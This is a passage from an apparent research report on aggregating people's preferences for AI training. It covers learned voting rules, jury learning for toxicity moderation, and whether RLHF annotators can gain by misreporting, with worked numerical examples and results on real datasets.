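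Such tests can miss manipulation by groups of voters. Li and colleagues improve each strategic ballot for the voter who casts it, treating the other ballots as fixed. In the earlier example, two of the 23 voters made B win the Borda count instead of C by moving A up their ballots. If ties go to C, a test that considered one liar at a time would find no voter who could gain by lying, because one false ballot can at best bring B level with C.

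Any network of this kind that a designer would want will sometimes let a voter gain by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to learned rules as well as handwritten ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that related theorems cover rules that return probabilities. Training can only make successful lies rarer, less rewarding or harder to find. An and Du describe methods that can certify a trained auction network over a limited range of inputs, but extending such guarantees to learned voting rules is still an open problem.

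### Who sets the goal, and who can check it

The designer sets the goal of a learned rule by picking the measure of welfare, as Anil and Bao point out. Designers also choose the simulated voters, the penalty for violating each principle and the kind of dishonest voter to train against. According to An and Du, it is an open problem who should make these choices and how other people could challenge them. Contributors could vote on the goal, but the designers would then need another rule to count that vote.

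Contributors could inspect a learned rule's code and the network's numbers, of which Anil and Bao's networks have about 10 million, but they would not learn from these why an option won. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with eight voters in which their network scored option *a* at 0.51 and option *b* at 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, *a* won, although the Borda count, Copeland and Stable Voting all elect *b*. A supporter of *b* could check a Borda count by hand, but could test the network only by changing ballots and running it again. An and Du mention work that approximates voting rules with simple decision trees, which people can read, but an approximation may be wrong in exactly the close cases that people dispute.

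None of these experiments combined ethical judgements. Most used simulated elections, and the real data were about food, puzzles, films and a French presidential election. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the French voters were already exaggerating, because voters tended to score candidates at the ends of the scale, though strong feelings could produce the same pattern. The tests show that networks can learn to count votes, but it is unknown whether the learned rules would suit a moral dispute with a lasting minority and options that some people refuse to accept, whatever they are offered in return.

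### Juries chosen by a person

Jury learning uses a trained model to predict people's judgements and lets a person decide whose judgements count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to deciding whether online comments are toxic. Judging toxicity is closer to making an ethical judgement than ranking sushi is, and people often disagree about it. In the data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

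The system reaches a decision in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, from the text, the annotator's past ratings and characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. A person, such as a forum's moderator, decides who should fill the 12 seats of a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The program randomly draws 100 juries that fit this description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
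4. It takes the median of the 100 averages and classes the comment as toxic if the result is at least 1.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.6 from women and 0.6 from men for some comment. A jury of six women and six men gives an average of 1.1, so the system labels the comment toxic. With four women and eight men, the average is 0.93 and the comment is acceptable. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which here is replacing two women with men. A user whose comment is removed could therefore learn how much the decision depended on the choice of jurors.

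Taking a median over many juries limits the damage if the model misjudges a few people, but not if it misjudges nearly everybody in the same direction. The model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. For Black annotators, whom the standard model had represented especially badly, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew only people's groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, and a person's group is only a rough guide to how they will judge.

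Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to each design a jury, and analysed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries with the original mix of annotators would have had. They changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions on average, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. That figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the jury system also predicts individuals better than the standard model does, which might have changed some decisions even with the original mix.

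In this report's terms, jury learning is closer to weighted averaging than to learned aggregation. The model learns people's views, but the jury seats are stated weights that anyone can read and dispute. These weights can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues warn that whoever fills the seats could leave out a group that the decision affects, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out alternatives, much as parties to a US trial can object to the removal of a juror. They also worry that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its simulated jury, and insist that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for the decisions.

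## Resisting false reports: rules compared on four sets of real choices

Two recent papers prove results about annotators who misreport, rather than only testing against simulated liars, but the results seem to contradict each other. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can gain by misreporting under existing training methods. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof, meaning that annotators cannot gain by misreporting, in a limiting case. Whether misreporting pays off matters because, as An and Du point out, annotators become strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers.

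### How a false preference can win

Suppose developers are choosing between two ways for a chatbot to answer a patient. The honest answer contains one unit of honesty. The evasive answer contains 0.1 units of flattery and one unit of bullet points. Of 100 annotators, 99 give honesty a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The remaining annotator gives flattery a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

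The developers estimate each annotator's preference vector, average the vectors and pick the answer with the higher score. If everyone reports truthfully, the honest answer scores 0.99 and the evasive one 0.001. But if the last annotator reports a weight of 100 on bullet points and 0 on everything else, the evasive answer scores 1 and wins.

Nobody cares about bullet points, including the annotator who lied about them. The lie is useful because the evasive answer has ten times as much bullet-point formatting as flattery. To win by exaggerating a real liking for flattery instead, the annotator would have to report a weight of more than 990.

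Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the welfare that honest reports would have produced. The construction works only if everyone else's preferences are weak compared with the strongest one the system accepts. If the developers capped every weight at 1, this lie would add only 0.01 to the evasive answer's score. Smaller lies could still change the result when the scores are closer.

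A method that protects the worst-off annotator can still reward false reports. Suppose option A is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, and option B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. A method that maximises the lowest value picks A. If the first annotator falsely reports preferences that make A worth nothing to them, the method switches to B, which they prefer.

Strategyproof methods can also choose answers that are much worse than the best one available. Suppose ten annotators each have a favourite answer that is worth 10 to them and nothing to anybody else, and an eleventh answer is worth 9 to each of them. The eleventh answer has a total value of 90, but random dictatorship picks one annotator's favourite at random, for a total of 10. If the eleventh answer were worth almost 10 to each annotator, its total would be almost ten times what random dictatorship achieves. Kleine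 Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method faces a case like this, in which it does worse than the best policy by a factor equal to the number of annotators.

### Taking medians of separate estimates

Their remedy gives up exact strategyproofness for an approximate version. It works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's preference vector from that person's comparisons alone.
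2. Mark out a range around each estimate, containing the other vectors that fit the person's answers reasonably well.
3. For each way the model could behave, take the median weight on every feature, using whichever vectors in those ranges make the behaviour look worst.
4. Train the model to behave in the way that has the best worst-case score.

In the patient example, the median weight is 1 for honesty and 0 for bullet points whatever the last annotator reports, so the honest answer wins.

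The proof assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. Only the sign of each feature's median weight then matters, and you can't move that median in your favour by misreporting your own weight, just as you can't on a single scale.

Without that assumption, lying about a median can pay. Suppose a chatbot can give an answer that is both honest and blunt, with one unit of each, or an answer that is neither. Three annotators have these weights:

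| Annotator | Honesty | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 3 | −3 |
| Third | −1 | −2 |

The medians are 1 and −2, so the honest, blunt answer scores −1 and loses. The first annotator wanted it to win because it is worth 0.5 to them. By reporting a weight of 3 on honesty, they raise the honesty median to 3 and the answer's score to 1. Earlier, taking the median of each number was strategyproof because people wanted the combined vector to be close to their own. These annotators instead care about what the chatbot does with the vector, which is arguably a more realistic assumption.

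Even with independent features, the guarantee is only approximate, because an error in estimating an annotator's vector can give a weight the wrong sign. The most that an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The comparisons must also cover every way the model might behave, including behaviour that would arise only if an annotator misreported.

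The bound on lost welfare has two parts. One shrinks as the number of annotators *k* grows, in proportion to √(*d*/*k*). The other is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so it grows with more annotators unless each of them also makes more comparisons. If the developers double the panel, each member has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this second part from growing. This is a worst-case bound, and actual losses could be much smaller.

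The first part relies on the median weight being close to the mean in a large panel, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around a centre. But suppose 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +4. The mean is +0.5, so more of the feature would raise total welfare. The median is −1 however many people take part, so the model will avoid the feature. Even when opinions follow a normal distribution, estimating the median takes about 57% more people than estimating the mean with the same precision.

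### Annotators who return every week

Hao and Duan (2024) argue in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* that medians can also go wrong when the same people give feedback repeatedly. In their model, each annotator reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and customers later reveal which they prefer. Annotators want influence, so under a median rule each wants to submit the report that the developers use. Someone with an unusual view would never be the median, so they do better to report something more ordinary. In equilibrium, everyone reports the same number, even though it may not match anyone's actual opinion.

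This doesn't contradict the usual proofs that medians are strategyproof, which assume that people don't care whose report produced the result.

Hao and Duan's remedy is to adjust each annotator's weight according to their accuracy. All annotators start with equal weight. After each round, the developers multiply each annotator's weight by 1 − αd, where d is the average squared gap between that annotator's reports and the customers' verdicts, which count as 1 or 0. With five annotators and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12.

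Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer an answer. If you report 0.7, your expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you claim to be certain, it is 0.3. On average, you would lose about 2.5% of your weight for the honest report and 3.6% for the exaggerated one. Whatever you think the chance is, reporting it honestly gives the smallest expected loss.

As the rounds continue, the average gap between the system's error and the best annotator's error shrinks towards zero, which a plain mean or median does not guarantee. Hao and Duan also ran simulations in which computer-generated annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts, and the most accurate annotators ended up with the most weight.

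The method suits predictions better than ethics because it needs a verdict to check reports against. On an ethical question, the customers' verdicts are just more opinions, and an annotator who disagrees with most customers would gradually lose influence. The proof also assumes that annotators want only influence. Someone who cared about a single issue could gain weight by answering honestly on other issues and then lie about that one.

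### One vector for a model's effect on everyone

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the problem of estimating preferences, and ask what a rule does to people once it has their reports. They consider a model that makes many choices between two options. The model's impact vector is

*ψ* = average of (*P* − ½) × *a*,

where *a* lists how far the first option exceeds the second on each feature, *P* is the chance that the model picks the first, and the average covers all the choices the model will face. To find a person's welfare, multiply each number in the impact vector by that person's weight on the same feature, and add up the results. Zero means that the model serves the person no better or worse than tossing a coin would.

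For example, suppose a chatbot faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the two answers differ by four units of candour, and in the other by four units of respect for privacy. If the chatbot always gives the more candid answer, the candour part of its impact vector is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. If it never does, that part is −1, and if it tosses a coin, it is 0. The privacy part is calculated the same way.

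Ana gives candour a weight of 5 and privacy a weight of 1. Ben prefers tact, so he gives candour −3, and he gives privacy 1. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Impact on candour | Impact on privacy | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest total, nobody below 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

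The first rule follows the average of the two preference vectors, as the Moral Machine program does. The average weight on candour is +1, so the chatbot is always candid, and Ben would be better off with a coin toss. Under the last rule, the chatbot gives the candid answer two-thirds of the time, as often as it can without harming him.

Each welfare figure is a weighted sum of the impacts, so a designer can first decide how a system should affect people and then find a model that has those effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape (here, a square) and that each impact inside it comes from exactly one set of model weights, ignoring differences that never affect a choice. The proof assumes that people's preferences are linear in the features and that the designer knows which choices the model will face.

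### Random dictatorship in a single model

When applied to a whole model, random dictatorship picks a contributor at random and deploys the model that person would like best. Ana's ideal chatbot is always candid, Ben's is always tactful, and both chatbots always protect privacy. As before, neither Ana nor Ben gains by lying about which model they prefer.

A developer doesn't need to hold this lottery or build a model for each person. A single model that is candid half the time and almost always protects privacy gives Ana and Ben practically the same welfare, on average, as the lottery would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match such a lottery for any number of people, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

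The equality holds for average welfare over all the choices, but not necessarily for each choice. The single model also keeps the randomness that critics of lotteries dislike. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and in a kidney exchange two identical pairs of patients could get opposite decisions.

The developers could also take a majority vote on every choice, which is strategyproof here, as random dictatorship is. Each vote has two options and records only which side a person is on, so exaggeration has no effect. Gibbard's 1977 theorem permits fewer strategyproof rules because it allows people to hold any ranking of the outcomes, whereas the preferences here have to be linear. However, a united minority would lose every dispute, as in the Moral Machine example.

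Random dictatorship can lose any amount of welfare compared with the best model. Suppose 99 people would slightly prefer a chatbot to mention users' medical histories, with a weight of 1 each, and one person would find it devastating, with a weight of −1,000. Never mentioning them reverses the signs, giving a total welfare of 1,000 − 99 = 901. Under random dictatorship, the chatbot mentions them 99% of the time, for an average total of about −883, compared with 0 for a coin toss.

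Such cases are hard to avoid without giving up strategyproofness, because a rule that took the weight of −1,000 into account would reward anyone who falsely claimed to feel that strongly.

### When pooled training is manipulable

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled training has the same effect, on average, as asking a random annotator. Suppose Ana and Ben judge every kind of choice equally often. Ana almost always picks the candid answer and Ben almost never does, so the pooled data are split evenly. A model trained on these data gives the candid answer half the time, as it would if it asked Ana or Ben at random for each question.

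This happens because of the same matching condition that made reward models follow the Borda count. When options are described by features, training makes the total amount of each feature in the model's picks match the total in the annotators' picks. The impact vector measures these totals, as long as the training questions are like the ones the model will face.

If every annotator answers with perfect consistency, pooled training is strategyproof, because an annotator can only choose a side on each question, and choosing the side they dislike moves the model away from what they want. If everyone also judges the same share of each kind of question, the result is random dictatorship.

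Real annotators are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who prefers an answer by one point picks it 73% of the time. If that person picks it every time instead, the preference looks stronger and the model shifts further towards that answer. In a panel of 100, this might raise the chance of getting that answer by 0.27 percentage points. The gain is tiny but always exists, so an annotator can manipulate pooled training in this case.

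The two papers therefore agree once their assumptions match:

| | Methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues attack | Pooled training, perfectly consistent annotators | Pooled training, inconsistent annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers estimate | Separate preferences for annotators or groups | One vector for everybody | One vector for everybody |
| What an annotator can exaggerate | Strength of preference | Nothing | Strength, by answering more consistently |
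| How the model chooses | Always the option with the best combined score | In proportion to the annotators' answers | In proportion to the annotators' answers |
| Can misreporting pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

Annotators gain by exaggerating when the system takes account of how strongly people seem to feel. With pooled data, this is hardly lying, since the annotator picks the answer they prefer every time. If all the annotators did this, their answers would be perfectly consistent, and the result would be the same as under the strategyproof rule.

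Whether lying helps also depends on how the model chooses. In the earlier Borda election with 23 voters, two people who ranked the options B, C, A made B win by moving A above C. Suppose the system instead picked each option with a probability proportional to its Borda points, which is 25/69 for C, 24/69 for B and 20/69 for A. The same lie would leave B's chance unchanged and move 2/69 from C, the liars' second choice, to A, their last.

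A chatbot often behaves more like the original election, since the last step of RLHF can make it nearly always give the highest-scoring answer. It is then no longer equivalent to a random annotator, so the proof of strategyproofness for the limiting case does not apply to it.

An and Du list other defences for such systems. Developers could replace Borda-like averaging with a rule that is harder to manipulate, model the differences between annotators explicitly, or collect richer answers than a choice between two options.

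### What protection costs on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rules on the kidney and food judgements described earlier, on the Moral Machine data, and on Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. They fitted a preference vector to each person, using between 5 and 20 features, and calculated how each rule would affect everyone's welfare. For Community Alignment, they used the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 comparisons, and described the answers by 15 features extracted from the text.

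The contributors had no particular reason to lie, and the researchers did not simulate lies. The tests therefore measure what is lost by using a strategyproof rule when people are honest, but not how much damage false reports would do under the other rules.

| Dataset | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | New choices that the fitted vectors predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
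| Kidneys | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 71% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is relative to the model with the highest total welfare. It grows as majorities get smaller, because random dictatorship then follows the less popular side more often. If every kidney choice had split people 83 to 17 and everyone had cared equally, the loss would have been 34%. The actual loss was less than half that, presumably because people split most evenly when little was at stake.

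The paper describes these losses as limited. They are far smaller than the unlimited losses of the worst case, but a quarter or two-fifths of the possible welfare seems a lot to give up for a problem that nobody has measured.

The Moral Machine figure is the least trustworthy. Its vectors correctly predicted only three in five of people's other choices. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, where lower is better, they scored 1.005, while always predicting 50–50 would have scored 0.69. The vectors apparently made people's preferences look much stronger than they were, and all the welfare figures depend on the strength of preferences.

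In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, people disagreed about direction, with some wanting more of a feature and others less. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agreed on direction but differed in strength. Yet random dictatorship lost more welfare on food than on Community Alignment. People who agree on direction can still often disagree about particular cases. For example, if two people both favour short drives and poor neighbourhoods, but one cares more about poverty and the other about distance, they will disagree when the poorer recipient is further away.

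The researchers also checked whether more flexible models of each person would change the results. Letting each feature's value level off or accelerate clearly improved predictions only for the kidney choices. Even for those, using the simpler vectors to pick the best model reduced welfare by only about 1%.

### Who was harmed, and what a floor does

On Community Alignment, maximising total welfare, pooled training and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Strategyproofness therefore doesn't protect people from harm. Someone who disagrees with most others can report honestly and still get a model whose choices they usually disagree with.

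Random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets when people's choices were highly consistent. Pooled training ranked second, far behind, although in theory the two become the same when consistent annotators share the questions equally. The gap may be because different people judged different questions in some of the datasets.

A floor on harm selects the model with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below a chosen level. It gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In Ana and Ben's example, keeping Ben at zero is equivalent to raising his weight from one half to five-sixths, where he and Ana cancel out on candour, and then breaking the tie so that he ends up at exactly zero. Here the floor reduces total welfare by a third.

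In the Community Alignment tests, the floors worked as intended, but average welfare fell as the researchers raised them towards zero. The paper graphs this drop without giving a figure. A few people accounted for most of it, and removing one of them from the dataset would have benefited everyone else. Developers who judge a model by average welfare would therefore have a reason to exclude the people the floors protect.

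The identity of those people is less certain. The researchers split each annotator's answers into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much each annotator's participation helped or harmed everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The correlation was 0.90 for kidneys, where people had answered hundreds of questions each, and 0.08 for the Moral Machine.

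Floors also reward false reports. Suppose Ben reports a weight on candour of −6 instead of his true −3. The average weight becomes negative, so the rule now favours tact, and the floor protects Ana instead of Ben. The chatbot gives the candid answer 40% of the time, which leaves Ana's welfare at zero and raises Ben's true welfare from 0 to 1.6. The same lie would gain him nothing under random dictatorship, because both reports imply the same ideal chatbot.

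The designer still has to decide how likely each person is to be drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues require the designer to fix these chances before anyone reports, and acknowledge that this gives power to whoever sets them. In pooled training, the chances depend, less visibly, on who joins the annotation pool and how much each person annotates. Neither method protects against a person who joins twice, because someone with two accounts has two chances of being drawn and can answer honestly on both.
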